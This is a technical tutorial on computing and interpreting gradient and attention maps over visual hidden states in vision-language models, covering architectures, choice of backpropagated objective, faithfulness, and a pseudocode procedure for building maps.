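# Gradient maps and attention maps over visual hidden states: how to compute, compare and test them

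## Visual hidden states, gradients and attention

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. Given a photograph of a street and the question "What colour is the bus?", it might return "red". The network represents the photograph as a set of vectors (lists of numbers), usually several hundred, each standing for one small piece of the image. It updates these vectors layer by layer, then produces a word.

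Researchers commonly use two kinds of map to show what happens to an image inside a model. An *attention map* scores each piece of the image by the attention weight it receives from other parts of the input. A *gradient map* scores each piece by how strongly a chosen output value, such as the log-probability of "red", responds to small changes in that piece's vector. The two maps look similar as coloured overlays on a photograph, but they measure different quantities.

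### From pixels to visual tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a transformer, the architecture behind language models, can classify images well when it receives them as a plain sequence of square patches. Vision-language models typically begin with a network of this type, called the *vision encoder*. It turns each patch into a vector and passes information between the vectors over many layers.

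A *projector* then converts the encoder's vectors into *visual tokens*, which are vectors of the same length as the language model's word embeddings. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented LLaVA, an early open model whose projector was a single trainable matrix.

A map over visual tokens can be no finer than the token grid, and the image area each token covers differs between models. Gemma 3 resizes every image to 896 × 896 pixels. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), its encoder splits the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, producing a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 vectors, which is then averaged down to 16 × 16. The language model receives 256 visual tokens, so each cell of a map covers 56 × 56 pixels. The model in the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) concatenates each group of four neighbouring patch vectors and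 passes the result through a small two-layer network, so each cell covers 28 × 28 pixels.

Gemma 4 12B Unified has no vision encoder. According to *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), it merges raw patches into tokens of 48 × 48 pixels and projects them directly. Unlike a token from a vision encoder, such a token contains no information from the rest of the image when it enters the language model.

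### Through the decoder layers

The language model receives one sequence, usually with the visual tokens first and the question after them. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors in Qwen2.5-VL as sitting in this sequence "like the embedding of any other token". The sequence then passes through a stack of decoder layers. The four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 has 34 of these layers.

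The vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is a *hidden state*, $h_i^{\ell}$. Where position $i$ belongs to the image, it is a visual hidden state, and $h_i^0$ is the projected embedding that enters the first layer. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the update, without its normalisation steps, as

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

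Here $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the attention module, which brings in information from other positions, and $f_i^{\ell}$ is the output of a feed-forward network, which works on position $i$ alone. Adding these outputs to the old state instead of replacing it is called a *residual connection*. For example, if the old state is (1, 2), attention adds (0.5, 0) and the feed-forward network adds (0, −1), the new state is (1.5, 1).

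Attention runs in several parallel *heads*. Each head multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices and obtains three shorter vectors per position. The *query* determines what a position draws on. The *key* determines how well a position matches the queries of others. The *value* is the content that other positions copy from it. For a position $s$ that draws on a position $t$, the *attention weight* is

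$$A_{s,t} = \mathrm{softmax}_t\left(\frac{q_s \cdot k_t}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Suppose the word "bus" has scores of 2, 1 and 0 with three visual tokens, and ignore all other positions. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the head adds up 0.67 of the first value vector, 0.24 of the second and 0.09 of the third. One last matrix converts this sum back to the size of the hidden state.

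A mask keeps every position from attending to later ones, so when the image comes before the question, a visual hidden state contains no information about the question. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state of the last position by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. A softmax turns the result into the *next-token distribution*, for example 0.8 for "red", 0.1 for "blue" and the rest spread over all other entries.

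Information about the bus reaches the word "red" mostly indirectly, moving first into the question tokens and from there to the answer. Zhang and colleagues showed this in LLaVA models with attention knockout. They blocked attention from one group of positions to another within a window of nine layers and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They used six types of question, with an average of about 920 image-question pairs per type, and the models answered nearly all of them correctly. In the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13b, blocking attention from the last position to the image made little difference for most question types. Blocking attention from the last position to the question lowered the probability by up to about 30% in one type. Blocking attention from the question to the image had the largest effect, with an average fall of about 60% in the first few layers and a second,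 smaller fall around layer 10. An attention map that shows only what the last position attends to therefore misses most of the path from image to answer. The evidence covers one family of models and answers of a word or a short phrase, so it may not apply to long descriptions.

Some newer models also feed the image in more than once. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that uses a design called DeepStack, which adds features from three intermediate levels of the vision encoder to the visual hidden states of the first three decoder layers. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested which entry point decides the answer by recolouring one object, such as a bus, at one entry point only. In the original DeepStack model, recolouring at the later entry points changed 63% of answers about the object, compared with 5% at the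 first. In Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, recolouring at the first entry point changed 65–74% of answers, and recolouring at the later ones changed none. A gradient with respect to the input embeddings alone treats the later features as constants, so in the original DeepStack model it would miss the route that usually decides the answer when the entry points conflict.

### Objectives, gradients and backpropagation

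A gradient is computed from a single number, the *objective*. In training, this number is the *loss*, which measures how wrong a prediction was. For next-token prediction, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so it is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 at 0.9. After training, a researcher can instead use any number that depends smoothly on the hidden states, such as the log-probability of "red" or the entropy (the spread) of the next-token distribution.

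The *gradient* of an objective with respect to a vector lists how fast the objective changes when each number in the vector changes. For example, if a hidden state has just two numbers, $h = (1, 2)$, and the objective is $J = 3h_1 - h_2^2$, then the objective's value is −1 and its gradient is (3, −4). Raising the first number by 0.01 raises the objective by 0.03, and raising the second by 0.01 lowers it by about 0.04. A simple way to reduce the gradient to one score is to take its length, which is 5. The calculation is the same for a real visual hidden state, which has thousands of numbers.

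*Backpropagation* computes such gradients for every hidden state in one pass. The model first runs forwards and stores its intermediate results. The procedure then starts at the objective and works back through the layers, asking at each step how much the number at the end would change if a number inside changed slightly. Write $g_i^{\ell}$ for the gradient at $h_i^{\ell}$. From the update rule above, the chain rule gives

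$$g_i^{\ell-1} = g_i^{\ell} + \sum_{j \ge i} \left(\frac{\partial (a_j^{\ell} + f_j^{\ell})}{\partial h_i^{\ell-1}}\right)^{\top} g_j^{\ell}$$

The first term is the gradient passed back unchanged through the residual connection. The sum covers every effect that position $i$ had in that layer, on itself and on all later positions that attended to it. So the gradient at a visual token includes the indirect path through the question tokens, which a map of the last position's attention omits. The gradient also depends on the question, even though the visual hidden state does not, because it is computed backwards from the answer. At the last layer, it is zero for every visual token, because the next-token distribution depends only on the last position's hidden state at that layer.

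Training uses the same procedure to compute gradients for the model's weights. To make a map, we keep the weights fixed and use the gradient with respect to the hidden-state vectors. This gradient is specific to one objective. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) reports that in Fast-WAM, a robot model that learns both to act and to predict the future, the gradients of the two losses share directions at layer 4 but are almost orthogonal at layer 28.

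### Two questions, and a third

An attention map shows how much weight each patch received, and a gradient map shows how the objective would change if a patch's vector changed slightly. Neither shows what would happen without the patch, which is what most people who look at a heat map want to know.

Attention weights are not enough to determine that, because a weight only multiplies a value vector. A weight of 0.67 on a vector close to zero adds almost nothing to the head's output, and later layers may not use what a head copied. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) warns that attention scores do not directly measure causal influence, a point central to the long dispute over whether attention explains a model's behaviour.

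Gradients fall short for a different reason: they are local. In the example above, suppose we remove the second number by setting it to zero, a change of −2. The gradient of −4 predicts that the objective will rise by 8, but it rises by only 4, from −1 to 3. In a deep network, the prediction can be even less accurate and can have the wrong sign. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects to gradient methods in general on the same grounds, because they measure sensitivity to tiny changes rather than to changes of the size people have in mind.

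Patches also affect the answer jointly. If the photograph shows two red buses, deleting either one may leave the answer unchanged while deleting both changes it, and a list of separate scores for single patches cannot express this. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, build their search for small sets of regions around such interactions. Du and colleagues point out that the tokens over an object can carry information from outside its box, so a high score at one position may be partly due to pixels elsewhere.

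Removal experiments address the third question directly, but each removal requires at least one new run of the model. Removing Gemma 3's 256 visual tokens one at a time therefore takes at least 256 runs, whereas a gradient map takes a single backward pass.

### From pixel gradients to hidden states

Gradient maps began with convolutional networks, the image classifiers that preceded vision transformers. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated the score of a class near a given image by a linear function, whose coefficients are the gradient at the pixels, and drew the size of the gradient at each pixel. In their reading, a large value marks a pixel that needs to change least to affect the score most. In the same year Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, took the other road and covered parts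 of the image to see how the output changed. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, then moved the gradient from the pixels to the last convolutional layer, which still has a spatial grid but holds more abstract features. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ positions of each feature map $A^k$ and uses the averages as weights:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

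The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so only evidence for the class remains. The maps were coarse (14 × 14 cells in the VGG network), but unlike pixel gradients, they differed clearly between "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph. They also looked much like occlusion maps but took far less computation.

Transformers have no convolutional feature maps, so gradient methods have to take the gradient elsewhere. For vision transformers, *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç et al., 2026) names LeGrad, which traces gradients to patch embeddings, and the method of Chefer and colleagues, which combines attention maps with their gradients. For models that generate text, *Entropy-Gradient Grounding* (2026) takes the gradient at the projected visual embeddings. Its maps on LLaVA 1.5 are more compact than those from a pixel-gradient method, though this comparison consists only of example images.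 Plain Grad-CAM is still used too. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 175 papers that apply it or a close relative to transformers, and found that 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. But the name Grad-CAM now covers many calculations. For a single standard vision transformer, the choice of layer, tensor within the layer and weighting gives well over 100 different maps. Some highlight the dog in the test photograph, some look almost inverted, and some from the final layer are nearly blank because the classifier receives only a separate summary token.

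### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two criteria for judging explanations, including maps like these. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The paper's example of a plausible but unfaithful explainer is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations to explain another model's decisions. Its explanations will sound right however that model made its decisions.

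Applying the second criterion to heat maps requires a version that an experiment can check. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes that the scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, the observed effects of a stated family of interventions. A map can then be faithful for some interventions, such as masking patches with grey, but not for others. Plausibility is easier to measure, and much of the early evidence for gradient maps is evidence of plausibility. Selvaraju and colleagues report that boxes drawn from Grad-CAM missed the labelled object in 56.5% of ImageNet images, compared with 61.1% for pixel gradients. This shows that Grad-CAM maps agree better with human annotation than pixel gradients do, but it doesn't show what the classifier used.

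A map can meet either criterion and fail the other. For example, a model may have learned that buses on streets with a certain kind of road sign are usually red, and answer from the sign. A faithful map would then mark the sign and look like a mistake, while a map that marks the bus would look plausible but misdescribe the model. Anyone who tries several layers and keeps the map that best outlines the object is selecting for plausibility, and Wall and colleagues note that this can happen without any intention to mislead.

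## Choosing the objective to backpropagate

The same photograph and question can produce many gradient maps, one for each number we choose to backpropagate. We might want to know which patches support the answer "red", which ones favour "red" over "blue", or which ones make the model unsure, and each of these needs its own objective. According to Wall and colleagues, authors who apply Grad-CAM to vision transformers tend to leave details such as the gradient target implicit.

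### How the objective enters the map

Just before the final softmax, the model has one score for every vocabulary entry, its *logit*. Write $z_k$ for the logit of entry $k$ and $p_k$ for its probability. If an objective $J$ depends only on the next-token distribution, its gradient at a visual hidden state $h_i$ has to pass through the logits:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial h_i} = \sum_k c_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial h_i}, \qquad c_k = \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k}$$

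The derivatives of the logits don't depend on the objective. The objective only sets the weights $c_k$ on those derivatives, so we can compare two objectives by comparing their weights.

The simplest choice is the logit of the model's own answer, with a weight of 1 for "red" and 0 for everything else. Its map shows which patches change the score for "red", including patches that change every other word's score by the same amount. Those patches don't affect the answer, because softmax probabilities stay the same when all logits shift equally. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that adding the same function of the input to all of a classifier's logits can change its logit gradients arbitrarily without changing its predictions. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) gives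 a working example, an image classifier altered so that all its logits depended strongly on one corner of the last feature map. The alteration badly distorted the logit-based Grad-CAM maps that should have located a football, but did not change the maps based on probabilities.

Ordinary classifiers behave better than that one, which was built to fail. In the tests of *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), gradient methods located the relevant region better with logits than with probabilities, although their overall results fluctuated between the two. A safer objective than the logit alone is the answer's logit minus the average of all logits. The weights on the logits then sum to zero, so a shift common to all words cancels out.

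### Log-probability and margin

The log-probability of answer $c$ is

$$\log p_c = z_c - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k$. The weights are therefore

$$\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial z_k} = t_k - p_k$$

where the target $t_k$ is 1 for the answer and 0 for every other entry. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the same expression with the opposite sign for the training loss, known as cross-entropy, so the two objectives give the same gradient norms. Backpropagating the probability instead of its logarithm multiplies every weight by $p_c$, which makes the map fainter or stronger but leaves its pattern alone.

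Since the probabilities sum to 1, we can also write the gradient of $\log p_c$ as

$$\sum_k p_k \left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial h_i} - \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial h_i}\right)$$

The log-probability compares the answer with every alternative, giving more weight to likely alternatives. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a matching result for Grad-CAM. The map for a class's probability is a weighted sum of differences between logit maps, and taking these differences removes regions that belong to a competing class.

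A vocabulary may have separate entries for spellings of the same answer, such as "red" and "Red". The log-probability of one then puts a negative weight on the logit of the other, so a patch that supports both can receive a low score. Summing the probabilities of all the spellings and backpropagating the logarithm of the sum avoids this.

The *margin* between two answers, $\log p_a - \log p_b$, equals $z_a - z_b$. Its weights are 1 for the first answer, −1 for the second and 0 for all others. It suits questions such as "why red and not blue?", but the researcher must name the second answer.

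### Entropy

The entropy of the next-token distribution is $H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$. It is zero when the model is certain and largest when all entries are equally likely. To find its weights, we need two derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial p_j} = -(\log p_j + 1), \qquad \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_k} = p_j(\delta_{jk} - p_k)$$

where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying them and summing over $j$ gives

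$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k(\log p_k + 1) + p_k \sum_j p_j(\log p_j + 1) = -p_k(\log p_k + H)$$

This formula doesn't include an answer, so an entropy map needs no target. The map shows which patches affect how spread out the prediction is, but not whether they increase or decrease the spread. A patch that makes "red" more certain can have the same gradient norm as one that makes it less certain.

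For a model with only two possible outcomes and $p = (0.9, 0.1)$, the weights are (0.1, −0.1) for $\log p_1$, about (−0.198, 0.198) for the entropy, which is 0.325, and (1, −1) for the margin. All three are multiples of (1, −1), and this holds for any pair of probabilities because the weights always sum to zero. The three gradients therefore differ only by a factor that is the same at every visual token. After we divide each map of gradient norms by its largest value, the maps are identical wherever the gradients are not zero. Signed scores would be reversed for entropy, because raising the probability of the likelier answer lowers the entropy.

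Yes-or-no questions come close to this case, so for them the algebra predicts the near-tie that *Entropy-Gradient Grounding* found between entropy and the log-probability of the top answer.

With three outcomes, the maps can differ. Suppose the model gives "red" 0.6, "blue" 0.3 and "green" 0.1. The weights are then:

| Objective | red | blue | green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "red" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
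| Log-probability of "red" | 0.40 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Margin of "red" over "blue" | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Entropy | −0.23 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

If one patch affects only the logit for "blue" and another affects only the logit for "green", equally strongly, then backpropagating the log-probability of "red" gives the "blue" patch three times the score of the "green" patch. With entropy, the "green" patch scores higher, because strengthening the least likely answer spreads the distribution more. With the margin, the "green" patch scores zero, and with the logit of "red", both patches do.

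### Where the maps fade

The log-probability of an answer has almost no gradient when the model is nearly certain of that answer. The gradient of the entropy is close to zero there too, and it is exactly zero at the uniform distribution, where $\log p_k = -H$ for every entry. It is also close to zero when the model splits its probability evenly between a few answers and gives the rest almost none. If "red" and "blue" each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy map is blank, even though any patch that shifts probability toward one of them would decide the answer. The gradient of $\log p_1$ with respect to the two logits is still (0.5, −0.5) in that case, and the gradient of the margin is (1, −1) at every probability.

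With two outcomes, the entropy weight has size $p(1-p)\,|\log\frac{p}{1-p}|$. It peaks at about 0.224 when the more likely answer has a probability near 0.82. When that probability reaches 0.99, the entropy weight has dropped to 0.045 and the log-probability weight to 0.01.

Rescaling a faint map brings back its pattern, but brightness can then no longer be compared between images, and rounding errors may make up much of what we see. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, every probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1, so code that runs the softmax in that format can return a blank map. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities to logits but make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM because of this fading.

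A gradient can also be small for reasons unrelated to the output. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that, one layer before the last, the next-token loss reaches a visual token only through text tokens' attention to it. Where that attention is weak, the gradient can be arbitrarily close to zero.

### The whole distribution

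Sometimes no single answer is the right target, as when a caption could continue in many ways. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after a small change measures how far the whole distribution moves, but its gradient at the actual input is zero for every patch. This is because the divergence is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise, so it is at its minimum at the actual input.

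*Jacobian Scopes* gets round this with a variant called Fisher Scope. It finds the direction in which a small change to the final hidden state would move the distribution most, and backpropagates the hidden state's component along that direction. A second variant, Temperature Scope, backpropagates the length of the final hidden state. Scaling up the hidden state scales up all the logits by the same factor, which sharpens the distribution. Temperature Scope therefore ranks tokens as entropy would if they could change only the scale of the logits. A full entropy gradient also includes changes in the logits' relative sizes.

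The tests used only text. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, deleting the tokens that these two variants scored highest reduced the probability of the correct word significantly more than deleting those scored highest by the best of the established gradient methods. The two variants were often only slightly better than the plain logit of the correct word. It is not yet known whether the advantage carries over to images, where hundreds of neighbouring tokens hold similar content.

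### Reference answers and training losses

When the model answers wrongly, backpropagating the log-probability of its own answer gives a different map from backpropagating that of the correct answer. Suppose the model gives "red" 0.7, "blue" 0.2 and "green" 0.1, and the bus is blue. The gradient of the log-probability of "blue" weights the gradients of the three logits by −0.7, 0.8 and −0.1, respectively. A patch scores high if a small change to it would move the model towards or away from the correct answer. The patch may hold evidence the model underused or something that misled it, and the gradient norm doesn't distinguish between the two.

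Models that predict quantities, such as a position or a robot's next movement, commonly train on a squared error. Write $\hat{y}$ for the prediction and $y$ for the recorded value. Then

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = \left(\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial h_i}\right)^{\top} (\hat{y} - y)$$

The gradient of the loss is the sensitivity of the prediction multiplied by the prediction error. Suppose a model predicts that a cup is 1.2 metres away, the true distance is 1.0 metres, and the prediction has a sensitivity of 3 to one patch and 1 to another. The patches' scores are 0.6 and 0.2. If the true distance were 1.2 metres, the error would be zero and the map would be empty, even though the prediction would depend on the patches exactly as before.

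When the prediction has several components, the error also changes the map's pattern. Suppose the model predicts a horizontal position, which depends on patch A with a sensitivity of 5, and a vertical position, which depends on patch B with a sensitivity of 1. If the horizontal position is exactly right and the vertical one is off by 0.5, the loss map gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 0.5. The map correctly shows where features affect the error, but anyone who reads it as a map of what the prediction depends on will wrongly conclude that A does not matter.

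Some robot models train with *flow matching*, a method for generating actions from random noise. Training mixes a recorded action $a$ with noise $\varepsilon$ to get $x_\tau = (1-\tau)\varepsilon + \tau a$, where $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the velocity $a - \varepsilon$ from this mixture. The loss is again a squared error, so the same formula applies, but each map depends on one random draw of the noise and of $\tau$. A map from a single draw can be misleading, so it makes sense to average over many.

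To find out what the predicted action depends on, it is better to backpropagate the prediction itself, for example one component of the velocity, than the loss. If several actions fit the same image, the best possible prediction is the mean of their velocities, which still leaves an error for each recorded action. For a model that predicts this mean, the loss gradients average to zero over the possible actions, while the average of their lengths stays positive. That average length mixes the sensitivity of the prediction with the spread of the actions.

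### Similarity and matching scores

Models in the style of CLIP do not write an answer. They encode an image and a text separately, as vectors $u$ and $v$, and compare them by the cosine of the angle between them. With $\hat{u}$ and $\hat{v}$ for the same vectors scaled to length 1, the similarity is $s = \hat{u} \cdot \hat{v}$, and its gradient at the image vector is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial u} = \frac{\hat{v} - s\hat{u}}{\lVert u \rVert}$$

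For example, with $u = (2, 0)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the cosine similarity is 0.6 and its gradient with respect to $u$ is $(0, 0.4)$. The gradient is perpendicular to $u$ because changing the length of $u$ does not change the angle. If the two vectors pointed the same way, the gradient would be zero.

Backpropagating the similarity between an image and a caption shows which patches affect the match with the whole caption, so the map for "a red bus by a church" can highlight both the bus and the church. A patch may also raise the similarity to almost every caption, a weakness the plain logit shares. Subtracting the similarity to a second caption, such as "a blue bus by a church", gives a margin that isolates the colour. Other models have a matching head, which outputs the probability that the image and text belong together. Because there are only two outcomes, the log-probability, the margin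 and the entropy give the same normalised map.

### Answers of several tokens

An answer usually consists of several tokens, and its log-likelihood is the sum of their log-probabilities:

$$\log P(y_1, \ldots, y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The gradient of the whole answer is therefore the sum of the gradients for each token, and the tokens do not contribute equally. Suppose the model writes "The bus is red". It gave "The" a probability of 0.6, because it might have started with "It", and gave "red" 0.95. The weight on the chosen token's logit is then 0.4 for "The" and 0.05 for "red", so the choice of an opening word can dominate a map meant to be about colour. For a short factual question, it is usually clearer to backpropagate only the token that carries the content. If a word is split into several tokens, the first is often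 the best choice, since it may almost determine the rest.

To compute the likelihood of a given answer, we feed its tokens to the model as if the model had written them, and read off the probability of each next token. This is called *teacher forcing*, and it is also used in training. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) gives the standard training loss, with each answer token predicted from the full input and the answer tokens before it. Teacher forcing on the model's own answer reproduces the probabilities from generation, but the later tokens of a reference answer follow text that the model might never have produced. For example, in the reference "a blue double-decker bus", the word "bus" is easy to predict from "double-decker", whatever the image shows.

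The words a model has already written in its answer can also largely determine the next word. Backpropagation cannot pass through the choice of a word, so the gradient treats these earlier words as fixed. If the image led the model to write "double-decker", and "double-decker" then made "bus" nearly certain, the map for "bus" may be almost empty even though the image influenced "bus" through the earlier word.

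*Entropy-Gradient Grounding* compared generated token positions in LLaVA-1.6. It used the map from one token to choose crops of the image, gave the crops back to the model, and measured how well it then answered. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, accuracy was 67.96% with the first token and between 65.27% and 67.37% with the second, third and fourth. On DocVQA, which uses scanned documents, the third token scored 65.28 and the first 65.07, nearly a tie. Answers in these benchmarks are mostly short strings read off the image, and the first token usually belongs to the answer. The first token would be a poor choice for a model that begins with "The image shows".

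The useful positions for entropy are those where the model is uncertain about something visible. *The Role of Entropy in Visual Grounding* (2025) examined a model trained to draw boxes around objects and found high entropy mainly at object nouns in the model's reasoning and at the box coordinates.

A single map for a whole sentence needs some way to give function words less weight. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) builds a map for each generated token from gradients with respect to attention weights. To weight each token, it subtracts the largest gradient on any text token from the largest gradient on any visual token, and sets the weight to zero if the result is negative. In "The young woman is wearing a floral dress", this is meant to keep "woman", "floral" and "dress" and drop "the" and "is". On a set of questions with labels for visual and filler words, this filter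 and a similar one for attention heads together raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 9.16 to 96.12. The combined map is a weighted sum of separately normalised maps, so it is no longer the gradient of any single objective, and its brightness has no direct meaning.

### When the predicted token stays the same

An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered, often invisibly, to make the model write a text of their choosing. A defender may want a gradient map to show which visual tokens carry the attack. *Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, ICML 2026) shows that the probability of the first output token can be the wrong objective for such a map. Suppose the model's output begins with "I" for both the clean image and the altered one. Under the paper's assumptions, the two gradients of the log-probability of "I" then differ only by a term proportional to the size of the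 alteration. The map therefore mostly shows why the model starts with "I", and little about why it writes what follows.

Backpropagating the likelihood of the entire unwanted text avoids this problem but takes more computation. *Localize and Neutralize* instead backpropagates the length of the final hidden state at the position that predicts the first token, essentially the same objective as Temperature Scope. The paper proves that, if the attack succeeds and the model behaves almost linearly nearby, this objective ranks visual tokens as the full likelihood does, up to an error that also grows with the alteration. The proof is weaker support for this objective than it seems, because a small alteration that barely changes the gradient of one smooth objective should barely change the gradient of another. The experiments are stronger evidence. The paper reports that blanking a small number of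 high-scoring tokens brought the success rate of attacks close to zero.

The finding also applies to ordinary images. If the answers for two images start with the same word and differ only later, the objective should include a token where they differ.

### Comparing the influence of image and text

So far, the scores have compared one patch with another. The same gradients can compare the image with the text. Wang, Shen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, do this with a method called GACD. At each step, it takes the gradient of the next-token logits with respect to every input token and adds up the absolute values of its entries. It then sums these scores over the visual tokens ($I^v$), the prompt ($I^p$) and the text written so far ($I^y$). The image's share is

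$$r = \frac{I^v}{I^v + I^p + I^y}$$

On questions about whether an object is present, InternVL2 had an image share above 50%, while LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2 were lower. In an example caption from mPLUG-Owl2, the share was low for punctuation and word endings and higher for objects, and it declined as the text grew. Objects that were not in the image tended to appear where the share was low.

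GACD uses these shares to adjust the output. It runs the model a second time with only the visual tokens tied to objects the model has already named, or with no visual tokens when the next word is not a noun. It then moves the logits away from those of the second run by an amount that depends on the shares. It can also end a description early when the image's share drops below a threshold. On a hard set of object-presence questions, mPLUG-Owl2's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 84.2%, while InternVL2's stayed at 85.8%. With LLaVA-1.5, the proportion of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 48.8% to 41.0%. Stopping early accounted for about two-thirds of this drop and also shortened the captions.

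These results show that the shares are useful for steering a model, but they are harder to interpret as measurements of how much it relies on the image. An image may contribute hundreds of tokens and a question only ten, so the totals depend on how finely a model divides the image. The sum $I^y$ also gains a term with every word the model writes, so the image's share can fall over a long caption even if the sensitivity to the image has not changed. Because GACD uses logits, it also counts changes that shift every word's logit equally and leave the prediction unchanged.

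### Matching the question to the objective

| Question | Objective | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Which patches support the word the model chose? | Log-probability of that token | Fades when the model is nearly certain |
| Why this answer and not that one? | Margin between the two | Leaves out all other answers |
| What would make the correct answer more likely? | Log-probability of the reference answer, with teacher forcing | Later tokens may follow from the reference text alone |
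| What affects the model's uncertainty? | Next-token entropy | Fades at certainty and at an even split |
| What changes the prediction when many answers would do? | Component of the final hidden state along the most sensitive direction | Tests so far cover text only |
| Which patches make the image fit a caption? | Similarity or matching score, preferably minus that of a second caption | One caption alone may light up generic content |
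| What does a predicted position or action depend on? | The predicted value, one component at a time | Needs a separate map for each component |
| Where do features affect the error on this example? | Training loss | Empty when the example fits perfectly |
| How much does the next word depend on the image compared with the text? | Log-probability of that word, with scores summed over image and text | Totals depend on the number of tokens |

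## Turning gradients at hidden states into a map

Once we have an objective, a single backward pass gives a gradient vector for every visual token. To turn those vectors into a map, we must choose where in the model to read the gradient and how to reduce each token's vector, which has thousands of entries, to one score. Either choice can change which patch gets the highest score.

### The procedure

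This pseudocode computes a gradient-norm map at the projected embeddings for the log-probability of one answer token:

```
freeze all weights; switch off dropout

V = projector(encoder(image))          # N visual tokens, d numbers each
V = detach(V); track gradients at V

logits = language_model(V, question)   # ordinary forward pass
J = log_softmax(float32(logits at last position))[answer]

G = gradient of J with respect to V    # N x d, one backward pass
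score[i] = length of G[i]              # one number per visual token

map = reshape(score, rows, columns)
map = map / sum(map)
```

Freezing the weights saves memory, because the gradients for seven billion weights would take 14 GB in a 16-bit format. Detaching `V` stops backpropagation at the embeddings, before it reaches the encoder. To get the gradient at a deeper hidden state, we track gradients from the embeddings in the same way and set the software to keep the gradient at the chosen layer, which it would otherwise discard. Functions that generate text usually switch gradient tracking off, so we run a separate forward pass for the map over the image, the question and any answer tokens before the one of interest.

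Several objectives can share a forward pass. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* backpropagates its two losses separately to the same tensor, so differences between the two maps cannot come from different inputs or different noise. We can also process several images at once by summing their objectives. Images in a batch don't affect one another, so each still gets its own gradient.

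### Placing the scores on the image

Visual tokens usually enter the language model row by row from the top left, so we can reshape the list of scores into a map. We first have to remove the scores of tokens that have no place in the image. Wall and colleagues describe this step for the summary token of a vision transformer, and it also applies to the markers that some language models insert at the end of an image or of each row. Using the wrong number of columns skews the map, but it can still look plausible. To check the layout, we can paint one corner of the image black and see which embedding changes most.

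Merging tokens only changes the size of the grid. In Qwen2.5-VL, each token covers 28 × 28 pixels, so an image that the model has resized to 1,120 × 840 pixels gives 40 columns and 30 rows. We have to undo that resizing before we lay the map over the original photograph.

Some models cut an image into tiles. LLaVA-1.6 typically receives an overview of the whole image and four enlarged tiles, so each point in the image has two scores. The safest option is to show the overview and the tiles side by side, which also shows which of them the answer is more sensitive to. To make a single map, we can spread each token's score evenly over the pixels it covers and add the results.

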